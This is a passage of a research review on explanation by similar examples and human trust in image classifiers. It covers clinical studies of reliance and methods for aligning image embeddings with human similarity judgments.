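The IBM researchers who named the meaning gap in 2018 expected odd-looking neighbours to make users distrust a prediction, but they offered no data on trust. Several teams have since shown similar cases to doctors and lay people, but most measured something other than trust.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Users trust a system when they expect it to help under uncertainty, and rely on it when they let its output change a decision. A hurried doctor may follow a system she distrusts, and another doctor may trust a system but rarely follow it. Relying on a system makes the final decision more accurate only when the system is right.

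Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people how far they agree with "I trust the algorithm". One measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_1-m}$$

Here $p_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's estimate, and $p_2$ is the person's estimate after seeing the model's. Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 30 weeks, the model's estimate is 26, and she changes her estimate to 27. The weight of advice is (30 − 27) / (30 − 26) = 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate.

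More reliance isn't always better. Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a person moves towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or doesn't move when it wasn't. If the pregnancy was really at 27 weeks, the sonographer was right to move towards the model's estimate. If it was at 30 weeks, she relied on the model too much.

The 2018 claim was about trust. The most direct experiment on mismatched neighbours, by Liu and colleagues, measured only accuracy.

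### Training on labels and human judgments together

Liu and colleagues wanted a single embedding that would both predict labels and place items as people would. They added a term for triplet judgments to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L=\lambda\Big[-\sum_{(x,y)}\log p(y\mid x)\Big]+(1-\lambda)\Big[\sum_{(r,\,x^+,\,x^-)}\max\big(d(r,x^+)-d(r,x^-)+1,\;0\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand sum is the cross-entropy over labelled images. The right-hand sum is a triplet loss over people's judgments that $x^+$ is more like the reference $r$ than $x^-$ is, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance. With $\lambda=1$ the model is an ordinary classifier, and with $\lambda=0$ it learns only from the triplets. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

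The four invented butterflies from the start of this report show what the new term adds. In embedding 1, orange A lies 2 away from orange B and 1 away from brown C, so the new term for the triplet "A is more like B than C" is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. In embedding 2, the distances are 1 and 2, so the term is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, while cross-entropy is the same for both embeddings.

For the chest X-rays, 100 online workers answered 20 questions each, producing 2,000 triplets, half as many as for the butterflies and moths. In some triplets, the worker chose a candidate from the other class over one from the reference's own class. These triplets made up about 16% of the butterfly answers and 21% of the X-ray answers, and the team also trained versions without them.

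### What people did with the neighbours

The team then recruited new lay participants to classify test images by comparing each one with a stored example from each class, such as one butterfly and one moth. The researchers hid the model's prediction so that participants would focus on how alike the images looked. The X-ray group first read a short guide to chest X-rays.

Some participants saw the nearest example from each class, which Liu and colleagues call neutral decision support. Others saw the nearest example from the class that the model predicted and the furthest example from the other class. The team called this arrangement persuasive, since it steers people towards the model's answer. A final group saw random examples. These are the shares of correct answers:

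| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest from each class, model trained on labels | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, model trained on labels and triplets | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, model trained on labels | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, model trained on labels and triplets | 97.8% | 90.0% |

Neighbours from the label-trained model were worse than random examples on butterflies and moths. On X-rays, the difference between the two was within the range of chance. Compared with neighbours from the label-trained model, those from the jointly trained model raised accuracy by 34.8 points on butterflies and moths and by 15.3 points on X-rays.

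These effects are large, but every group saw examples of some kind, so the results don't show whether the label-trained neighbours were worse than no examples. For butterflies and moths, the joint model used 50 numbers per image and the label-trained model used 512, so the models differed in embedding size as well as training. The researchers had chosen each version because it did well in simulations.

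The label-trained X-ray network was right 97.3% of the time, while lay people who saw the best neighbours but not its prediction were right 79.1% of the time. Neighbours alone are a poor substitute for a prediction this accurate, although they may still help a user check it.

### A preference too small to explain the result

If the joint model improved decisions because its neighbours looked more like the test image, people should notice the likeness. The team tested this by showing 30 people a test image with two neighbours from the predicted class, one chosen by each model, and asking which looked more like it. People chose the joint model's neighbour 53.2% of the time (margin of error 3 points). On X-rays, 50 people chose it 51.6% of the time (margin of error 7 points), which could be due to chance.

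A rough calculation shows how badly this fits the accuracy figures. The butterfly class contained two species, peacocks and ringlets, and the moth class also contained two, so a random example from the right class shows the right species about half the time. If people answered correctly whenever it did and guessed otherwise, they would be right 50% + 25% = 75% of the time with random examples, close to the observed 77.5%.

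By the same reasoning, 95.3% accuracy means the joint model found the right species about 91% of the time, and 60.5% means the label-trained model found it only about 21% of the time. People should then have preferred the joint model's neighbour about 85% of the time, not 53%.

The most natural explanation is that the other neighbour made the difference. The accuracy of a decision depends on the contrast between the two examples, but the preference test compared only neighbours from the predicted class. Suppose that people rate likeness from 0 to 10, and the test image shows a butterfly:

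| | Nearest butterfly | Nearest moth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained model | 6.9 | 7.1 | Moth (wrong) |
| Joint model | 7.0 | 3.0 | Butterfly (right) |

The two butterflies are almost equally good, so a preference test between them would come out near 50%. The moths account for the difference in accuracy.

The simulations suggested the opposite, but they were a poor guide to how real people performed. Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues used a model trained only on people's triplets as a stand-in for a person. It judged the joint model's other-class neighbour to be closer to the test image than the label-trained model's in 97.5% of cases. A moth that looks more like the butterfly should make the question harder. Yet the stand-in answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with either model's neighbours, while people scored 60.5% with the label-trained model's and 95.3%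 with the joint model's.

The gain in accuracy is a strong result, but we don't know that greater likeness caused it. Liu and colleagues didn't report asking people to compare the other-class neighbours, which could have settled the question.

### Did the triplets just supply more labels?

People usually judge two butterflies to be more alike than a butterfly and a moth, so triplets carry some information about labels. Any extra training on labels might therefore have had the same effect. The team tested this on drawings of two kinds of fictional insect that varied in head size, body size, tail length and texture. Only head and body size determined the label.

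A formula played the part of the person. It measured the distance between two insects across the four features, with a chosen weight for each, and always picked the nearer candidate. In the main test, its sense of similarity agreed fairly well with the labels. If it had labelled each insect by copying the most similar one, it would have been right 92% of the time. The team trained four models and gave the simulated person one neighbour from each class:

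| Training | Preferred to the label-trained model's same-class neighbour | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | | 89.7% |
| Labels, plus triplets computed from the labels | 50.9% | 72.3% |
| Labels, plus the simulated person's triplets that agreed with the labels | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| Labels, plus the simulated person's triplets with both candidates from one class | 89.0% | 96.0% |

Triplets computed from labels made decisions worse, possibly because the model overfitted (learned its training data too closely). In the last row, both candidates come from the same class, so the answer can't reveal which class is which, yet these triplets helped as much as the others. The benefit therefore came from the simulated person's sense of similarity.

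This supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice, since the simulated person preferred the new neighbours 89% of the time and real people barely preferred them.

In another version of the test, the team made the simulated person attend only to tail length and texture, which don't predict the label. Decisions were 75.9% correct with the joint model and 75.3% with the label-trained one. Neighbours that match a person's sense of similarity improve decisions only if that person notices something relevant to the label. A patient who compares moles by size would gain little from neighbours of the same size if size didn't matter to the diagnosis.

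### Doctors' reactions to odd results

Some of the best evidence on trust comes from pathologists, who examine tissue for disease. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents a search tool that finds similar tissue images from past patients. Twelve pathologists used it on prostate images that experts had disagreed about. When a result looked nothing like the image they had searched with, one pathologist commented, "That fact is making me doubt this thing." This is close to what the IBM researchers predicted, although it is one user's remark.

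Each pathologist used a plain version of the search for three images and a version with steering tools for three others. With the tools, users could crop the part of the image that mattered or mark good results and ask for more like them. They could also move a slider for a medical concept, such as fused glands. The slider shifts the query's embedding $q$ along a direction $v$ that the team had learned from labelled examples:

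$$q'=q+a\,v$$

The number $a$ is the slider setting. In a separate test, pathologists rated how strongly the results showed the chosen concept, without knowing which results came from the slider. Their average rating rose from 2.6 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

Two later studies added explanations to a model's predictions. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the stage of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with prototypes as well. A prototype is part of a training image that the model compares with the new image, so it explains the estimate by example. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, followed the same three steps with 116 clinicians. Their system's explanations named features of the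 lesion in dermatologists' own terms and outlined where they were.

| | Stated trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues: steering tools against plain search | Rating of the system's capability rose from 4.7 to 6.0 out of 7 | Not reported | No significant change |
| Nicolson and colleagues: prototypes against the estimate alone | Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, not significant | Weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71, not significant | Average error went from 15.7 to 14.3 days, not significant |
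| Chanda and colleagues: dermatologists' reasons against the diagnosis alone | Rose significantly | Agreement with the system rose from 77.1% to 79.5% | Went from 72.3% to 73.2%, not significant |

The steering tools raised trust, but the pathologists may have valued the control as much as the better results. The largest change was in their rating of whether the system seemed to act in their interest, which rose from 2.6 to 5.8 out of 7. The embedding stayed the same, so the study can't show how a better-matched one would affect trust.

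The clearest sign that trust depends on a match with people's own reasoning comes from Chanda and colleagues, who found that clinicians' trust rose more when the system's explanations overlapped more with theirs. This is a correlation, and the explanations were written reasons and outlines, not similar cases. Even the doctors did not agree closely about the reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the system. Clinicians in HIV care similarly said in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) that their trust depended on how the system's predictions compared with their own judgment.

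The prototypes affected clinicians very differently. One clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days after they appeared, and another's rose by 4.6 days. One participant couldn't see why some prototypes came from different stages of pregnancy, and another found that the highlighted areas often had nothing to do with the test image. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which might be chance in a group of ten. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some people's trust fell because the explanations did not match how sonographers estimate age by eye.

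In that study, distrusting the model would have made the clinicians' estimates less accurate. The model's average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the clinicians' even with its help, so most of them would have done better to follow it more closely.

### Ignoring the neighbours, believing the prediction

The largest trial of similar cases had a null result. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 raters from 41 countries, over half of them certified dermatologists, to diagnose skin lesions, first alone and then with one of several kinds of help. Codella, who led the work that named the meaning gap, was a co-author.

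When raters saw the network's probability for each of seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Their accuracy did not improve when they saw similar images with known diagnoses, retrieved by the same network. They took about 16.5 seconds per case with the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the images as the trial went on.

Users who stop looking at similar cases no longer rely on them, but not necessarily because the cases looked wrong. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that working out a diagnosis from the images takes more effort than reading one from the probabilities. They also note that a different form of image search might still help. A meaning gap is likely because the network had learned from diagnoses, but the trial did not compare its neighbours with better-matched ones.

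Other evidence suggests that people often believe a prediction even when they disagree with the model about what looks similar. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 950 online participants. Two of the four methods they tested, ProtoTree and ProtoPNet, classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same matches, yet participants judged 62.8% of its wrong predictions to be correct. For ProtoPNet, the figure was 53.6%, and the model's scores had no significant relationship with people's ratings.

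Participants could not see the name of the bird, so they had to judge the prediction by the explanation. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

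*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises this design because people's ratings of vague qualities on a fine scale vary widely. It also objects that HIVE hid the strength of each match and grouped the prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. These objections weaken the 0.06 figure more than the finding that people believed wrong predictions. The HIVE studies didn't compare well-matched with badly matched prototypes, so better matches might have made people believe the predictions even more.

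In general, people seem to be poor at deciding when to believe a system. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 20% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Four of the datasets also included explanations. In the one Chanda and colleagues collected from dermatologists, explanations did no better than plain advice.

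Berger and colleagues found that decisions were more accurate when the person and the AI judged separately and a second person decided the cases where they differed. For the dermatologists, this improved accuracy by 3 points. The finding also supports showing a neighbour from each class without the prediction, as Liu and colleagues did, because the user can then form an independent view.

### When distrust is the right response

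An odd neighbour may give users good reason to doubt a prediction, although the 2018 papers treated a loss of trust as a problem to solve. In the earlier example of the grainy camera, the nearest neighbour of an orange moth was a brown moth whose photograph had the same grain. A user who found this strange would be right to doubt the prediction, since the network might fail on photographs from another camera. If the system had shown a similar orange moth instead, the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

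Liu and colleagues raise this problem themselves. A system could predict the label with one model and use a second model, trained only on human similarity, to find an attractive example. Because the example would not come from the model that made the decision, showing it would be "persuasion rather than justification". They trained a single model for both tasks to avoid this.

A single embedding reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the label can still depend on directions that hardly affect the distances. In a joint model with 50 numbers per image, one direction could encode the camera's grain and determine the label, while training on the triplets arranges the other 49 by appearance. The nearest neighbour would then look right to a person but have little to do with the prediction.

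People can also misread a faithful example. Poché and colleagues describe two items that are both red and round. A person may assume that the model matched them by colour when it used shape. A mismatched neighbour makes the user wonder how the model works, whereas a good match may reinforce a wrong idea of it.

Letting the neighbours make the prediction, as in the IBM team's skin-lesion system, gives a stronger guarantee that they are the actual reason for it. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) did this for language models by taking a trained network's embeddings and replacing its final step with a simple method such as a nearest-neighbour vote. Accuracy was largely comparable to the original network's on two tasks, detecting toxic language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The new predictions can still differ from the original network's.

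The guarantee holds only if the user sees all the neighbours that voted. In the first worked example of voting, five stored photographs predicted "moth" by three votes to two, but two of the three nearest were butterflies. If the system displayed only those three, the user would see mostly butterflies beside the word "moth". Looking through all the neighbours that voted becomes tiring as their number grows, but using fewer may lower accuracy. Su and colleagues describe this as a choice between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity.

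Persuasion also works whether or not the model is right. In Liu and colleagues' persuasive arrangement, lay people classified X-rays correctly 90% of the time because the model they were following was nearly always right. When the model is wrong, the arrangement shows the closest example of the wrong class and the least similar example of the right one. The researchers used the arrangement to test the embedding and advised against using it in practice.

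Tschandl and colleagues measured the harm of following a faulty system, though theirs showed probabilities instead of neighbours. They altered the network's output so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had been right. Among 155 raters, a median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3, and the altered output misled experts as well as beginners. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that clinicians relied too much on AI in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

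Distrust is useful only if people can tell what caused the odd result. Several pathologists in Cai and colleagues' study couldn't at first. When the search kept returning a condition they had not considered, some wondered whether the algorithm was wrong or they had missed something. They tested this by cropping out the feature they suspected of misleading the search and searching again.

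## Can an embedding be taught human similarity without losing accuracy?

The pathologists changed only the query when they cropped an image, but researchers have also used people's judgments to change the embedding itself. Adjusting a network towards human similarity might make it worse at its original task, but in most tests so far, accuracy has held steady or risen. Most of those tests concerned similarity between kinds of object, such as dogs and lorries, and there is much less evidence about items that share a label.

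### Reweighting a frozen embedding

The smallest change leaves the network as it is and adjusts how much each number in the embedding counts. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, who had online workers rate pairs of images from 0 to 10, predicted the rating for images $i$ and $j$ with a weighted product:

$$\hat{s}_{ij}=\sum_{k}w_k\,z_{ik}\,z_{jk}$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of image $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that number. The weights are fitted to the real ratings, with a penalty for large weights. If no weight is negative, the prediction is the usual dot product after stretching each axis by the square root of its weight.

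The four invented butterflies show why stretching can be enough. In embedding 1, the first number records wing colour but has too little weight, so orange A lies closer to brown C (1 away) than to orange B (2 away). Multiplying the first number by 3, which corresponds to a weight of 9, moves C to a distance of 3 from A and leaves B at 2. The embedding then passes all eight comparisons instead of four.

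In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) argued that using one weight for each number in an embedding is too restrictive. Rotating an embedding need not change any prediction, so a single axis may not match anything people notice. They replaced the list of weights with a full table of weights, as in the bilinear similarity of early image search.

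They tested this on 208 photographs of 16 bird species. Online workers had said which birds looked most like a query, which gave 112,784 comparisons. These are not all separate answers, because a worker who picked the two most similar birds out of eight contributed 12 comparisons at once. The embeddings came from VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet:

| Method | Weights to fit | Human choices predicted |
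|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | None | 67.8% |
| One weight per number | 4,096 | 78.0% |
| Full table | Up to 16.8 million | 90.3% |

The best-fitting table allowed bird X to be more similar to bird Y than Y is to X. Attarian and colleagues connect this with Tversky's finding that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric. But a symmetric table has about half as many free weights, so the asymmetric table's extra flexibility could also explain its better fit.

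A fit with this many weights can succeed by luck. Suppose a researcher has ten judgments and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, all unrelated to what people see. Each number matches any one judgment half the time, so it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. About four numbers will therefore match every judgment by chance. A fit that favours those four will look perfect on these judgments but predict new ones no better than guessing.

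With about 185 weights per training comparison, the bird team expected severe overfitting but found only mild overfitting. As the table grew, accuracy on comparisons held back from training rose more slowly than accuracy on the training comparisons, but it did not fall. However, the held-back comparisons showed the same birds as the training ones, and accuracy dropped when the team held back whole images, although the methods ranked in the same order. Accuracy on new images is the relevant figure for a shop or hospital that keeps adding images. *Words are all you need?* also reports unstable results from reweighting networks with a small set of judgments.

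### A transform that keeps the neighbourhoods

Picking the odd one out from a dog, a lorry and a banana gives no information about which of two dogs looks more like a third. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tested a fit that ignores this. They fitted a linear transform, $x'=Wx+b$, with an ordinary penalty on large weights, to the 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 online workers had given about THINGS photographs.

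For one CLIP model, agreement with people rose from 46.7% to 60.1%, but only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept their original nearest neighbour. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero unless the weight helps match the human answers, and features that distinguish one dog from another do not help match them.

The team's remedy, called gLocal, adds two terms that protect the original embedding:

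$$\min_{W,b}\;(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\lVert W-cI\rVert^2$$

The first term, $L_{\text{global}}$, is small when the transformed embedding gives a high probability to the pair that people chose. The last term pulls $W$ towards $cI$, a transform that stretches every axis equally and so leaves the order of neighbours unchanged. $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control the balance between the terms.

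The middle term, $L_{\text{local}}$, uses ImageNet photographs and needs no human answers. For each photograph, it converts the similarities to all the others into shares that add up to 1, once in the original embedding and once in the transformed one. If three other images have original shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss is 0.80 when the transform preserves those shares, which is the lowest possible value, and 1.97 when it reverses them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

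These are the results for the same CLIP model:

| | Original | Plain fit | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy after five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for spotting images from outside a class (AUC, out of 100) | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The plain fit agreed better with people but lost 20 points of accuracy at learning new classes. gLocal kept the agreement and slightly improved accuracy. The transform also raised agreement on three other sets of human judgments, collected with different methods. On one of them, the correlation with people rose from 0.36 to 0.73. Fitting the transform to deliberately wrong answers either changed nothing or made the embedding much worse, so the improvement depends on the content of the human answers.

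Two CLIP models trained on other data lost up to 1.1 points of accuracy on a collection of textures and on the 100 fine classes of CIFAR-100. Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved at sorting images into broad groups but showed no consistent gain elsewhere. The team guesses that these networks may not encode the concepts that people use, in which case no linear transform could recover them.

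gLocal also treats a preserved neighbour as a success. If the original embedding gives an orange butterfly a brown neighbour, the local term works to keep it. The method repairs the arrangement of broad categories, but a system that shows neighbours within a category would mostly show the same ones as before.

### Manufacturing more judgments

AligNet, a later method from an overlapping team, changes the whole network. Human answers are too scarce to retrain large networks directly, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used them to train one model that could then label millions of new triplets:

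1. They fitted a linear transform for SigLIP-So400m, a large image-text model, to the THINGS answers. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. This model became the teacher.
2. They placed 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in the teacher's embedding and grouped them into clusters. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each triplet, they calculated the probability that the teacher would pair each two of the three images.
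4. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities.

In the first step, the target was an estimate of how people's answers would divide, so a triplet that splits people evenly trains the teacher to be uncertain. The students' loss compares two sets of probabilities:

$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{3}p_{s,c}\log\frac{p_{s,c}}{q_{s,c}}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

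For each of $B$ triplets, $p$ holds the teacher's probabilities for the three possible pairs and $q$ holds the student's. A triplet adds nothing to the sum if the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher's are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 and the student's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it adds 0.34. The last term discourages the student's weights $\theta$ from moving far from their starting values $\theta_0$.

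The team tested the students on a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some triplets showed three different categories. On these, the students' agreement with people rose from between 35% and 57% to between 66% and 69%. Other triplets showed three images of the same category, which is the comparison that matters for the meaning gap. Guessing gives 33%:

| Student | Original | Copied from the teacher before it learned from people | Full method |
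|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| DINOv2 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| DINOv1 | 62.9% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

The ImageNet classifier gained 14 points, 11 from copying a better network and three from human judgments. For the other students, human judgments added between three and seven points compared with copying alone. DINOv1's score had no net change. For comparison, one person's answer matched the majority of four others 65.9% of the time on these triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered in words, scored 61.3%.

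Even a gain of three points is surprising, because the THINGS answers compare only different kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that the broad human structure combines with the fine structure already in the teacher. On older ratings of images from a single category, the students improved for animals and cars but not for fruit, furniture or vegetables, possibly because THINGS has fewer of these.

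The retrained students also did better at ordinary tasks. They learned new classes from a single example more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. But the SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic versions of objects, such as sketches and sculptures.

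### Training on closer comparisons

A more direct way to teach similarity within a class is to ask people to compare images that differ in smaller ways. For *DreamSim* (2023), Fu, Tamir and colleagues generated triplets of images with text-to-image models and asked people which of two images was more like the reference. The images differed in pose, perspective, foreground colour or number of items, all of which can vary between images with the same label.

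*Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), a paper on originality in generated images, describes DreamSim, a measure built by combining embeddings from several networks and fine-tuning them on about 20,000 human-judged triplets. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their new embeddings.

Generated images let researchers control what varies, but a measure that learns from them could fail on real photographs. *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, an account of the same project, reports that the measure carried over well to real images, where it beat earlier learned measures and large vision models at retrieval. The measure depends mostly on foreground objects and what they are, though it also responds to colour and layout. This may suit photographs of objects better than X-rays, which often have no separate foreground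 object.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned vision models on human similarity judgments to see how this affected their other abilities. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals on many tasks. Performance was largely unchanged on others, including specialised ones with medical images and frames from 3D environments.

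Unchanged accuracy would reassure a hospital, but it is not evidence that a scan's neighbours look more alike to a doctor. Testing that would require doctors to judge how similar the scans look.

### Describing items instead of comparing them

Descriptions are another source of similarity, because two items are alike if people describe them similarly. One version uses interpretable dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "colourful", that researchers derive from odd-one-out answers. A linear model learns to predict each dimension from a network's embedding, and the predicted dimensions then give the similarity between any two images, even ones nobody has judged.

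Predictions of this kind match people's similarity judgments closely on mixed collections, with correlations of up to about 0.9. For collections of one kind, such as 120 pictures of vegetables, the best correlation was 0.54. This is probably because the dimensions come from comparisons between different objects, so few of them separate one vegetable from another.

Written captions can record those finer differences. *Words are all you need?* tested them on separate collections of animal, furniture and vegetable images, and on audio recordings and videos. People wrote about ten captions per item, and a language model turned the captions into embeddings. On average, similarity between these caption embeddings matched human ratings better than similarity between embeddings from image, audio or video networks. Combining caption and network embeddings worked best.

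The combination had only one fitted number, the weight given to the captions. The team chose it using ratings of all 190 pairs among 20 items. Fitting one number to 190 ratings carries far less risk of overfitting than fitting 4,096 numbers.

Captions also take less work to collect than ratings. A collection of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs to rate but only 50,000 images to describe. However, someone must also describe every new query. The team tried computer-generated captions and got poor results, though newer captioning models may do better.

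Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, extract the description from the image's embedding itself by splitting it into a weighted sum of learned directions, many of which correspond to concepts such as stripes or long sleeves. The similarity of two images is the cosine similarity of their concept weights, and users can change how much each concept counts.

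Suppose one dress scores (1, 0, 1) on the concepts (stripes, flowers, long sleeves) and another scores (0, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5. A user who doesn't care about patterns can set the first two concepts to zero, which raises the similarity to 1. Relevance feedback in early image search changed feature weights in a similar way, but those features rarely had names.

In the clothing tests, ignoring the relevant concepts raised the average similarity of striped and plain garments from 0.55 to 0.72. Doing the same for V-necks and round necks raised it only from 0.63 to 0.64, probably because patterns and other details dominated the comparison. The concepts came from one collection of clothes and also worked on another.

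But the measure almost ignores colour. A photograph scored 0.997 against its greyscale copy and 0.956 against a copy with inverted colours, so an orange butterfly and a brown one could score as nearly identical. Roberts and colleagues left a comparison with human judgments to future work, so the method offers control over similarity, but there is no evidence yet that its default setting matches how people judge it.

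### Similarity by anatomy and finding

In medicine, people's judgments of overall similarity may be the wrong thing to teach an embedding. *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) shows a chest X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lung, along with ten others that a radiologist ranked by disease and severity. The radiologist put the X-ray that looked most like the patient's overall in last place.

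Their system is meant to ignore the irrelevant parts of the image. A network first learns to detect the disease, and a standard method maps the pixels that contributed most to its decision. A second network then learns to detect the disease from these maps alone, and its embeddings supply the neighbours. The system's rankings agreed with the most experienced radiologist's better than those of the other methods they tested, and its performance fell within the range of disagreement between radiologists. The test used only ten query images for fluid around the lung and five for possible pneumonia, each with ten images to rank.

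Other systems take the definition of similarity from existing medical records. *RadIR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses 377,110 chest X-rays and 25,692 CT scans with their written reports. A program splits each report into findings on 90 parts of the body, and a language model for radiology scores how closely two reports agree about each part. If two reports describe a twisted aorta and a third describes a straight one, the images from the first two count as more alike with respect to the aorta. The image network learns to rank images in the order given by these scores.

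A doctor can then search for X-rays with a similar heart and ignore the lungs, which answers Goodman's objection that similarity means little unless it is clear in what respect things are similar. When the search specified a body part, the share of relevant CT scans retrieved in the first five results averaged 66.3%, compared with 54.4% for an earlier model. On X-rays, the figures were 26.6% and 21.5%. The earlier models were at a disadvantage because they could not take a body part as input.

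The reports supplied both the training signal and the test, so these figures measure how well the network learned to imitate similarity between reports. The team assumed that a report records everything important in an image. It did not test diagnosis or ask radiologists to judge the retrieved images.

Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, connect similarity and diagnosis more closely. Their system stores several examples of each finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lung. It divides a new X-ray into patches and computes the cosine similarity between each patch and each stored example. The highest value becomes the score for that example:

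$$s_{k,m}=\max_{h,w}\;\cos\big(p_{k,m},\,f(h,w)\big)$$

Here $p_{k,m}$ is the $m$-th example of finding $k$, and $f(h,w)$ is the embedding of the patch at position $(h,w)$. A simple final layer predicts the diagnosis from these scores alone.

Before using the system, doctors can delete stored examples that rely on something irrelevant. During a diagnosis, they can reject a finding, which sets its scores to zero, or draw boxes around areas that the system should consider or ignore. In the team's example, the system predicts that heart problems have caused fluid in the lungs, based on lung fluid and an enlarged heart. The doctor sees that the heart is normal, rejects the enlarged heart finding and marks a cloudy area, and the prediction changes to tuberculosis.

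Across three medical collections, the system's F1 score was up to 4.5% higher than those of other interpretable methods. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The comparison with interpretable methods doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using the system instead of an ordinary network. The method also relies on labels for findings rather than judgments of similarity, so two patches with the same finding could still look quite different to a doctor.

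### Does the prediction still come from the same embedding?

A better neighbour explains a prediction only if the two are connected. The methods differ considerably in this respect:

| Method | Human input | Connection between prediction and neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, Attarian and colleagues | Online workers' comparisons of birds | The classifier keeps the original embedding, and the neighbours come from a reweighted copy |
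| gLocal | Online workers' odd-one-out answers | A new classifier can use the transformed embedding |
| AligNet | The same answers, extended by a teacher | A new classifier can use the retrained embedding |
| DreamSim | People's choices between generated images | It measures similarity and makes no prediction |
| Captions | Online workers' descriptions | Neighbours depend partly or wholly on the text, which an image classifier doesn't use |
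| RadIR, Zhang and colleagues | Radiologists' reports | It retrieves images and makes no diagnosis |
| Huy and colleagues | Labels for medical findings | The similarity scores determine the prediction |

A classifier's final weights can compensate for a stretched embedding, so a developer could rearrange the neighbours to suit people without changing any predictions. A classifier that relied on camera grain would still rely on it afterwards, even though it uses the same embedding.

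This seems to conflict with the plain linear fit, which lost 20 points of accuracy. The classifier in that test had only five examples per class. The fit had probably shrunk many useful directions almost to nothing, and a classifier needs more data than that to use them. The trade-off between human similarity and accuracy depends partly on how much labelled data is available after the change.

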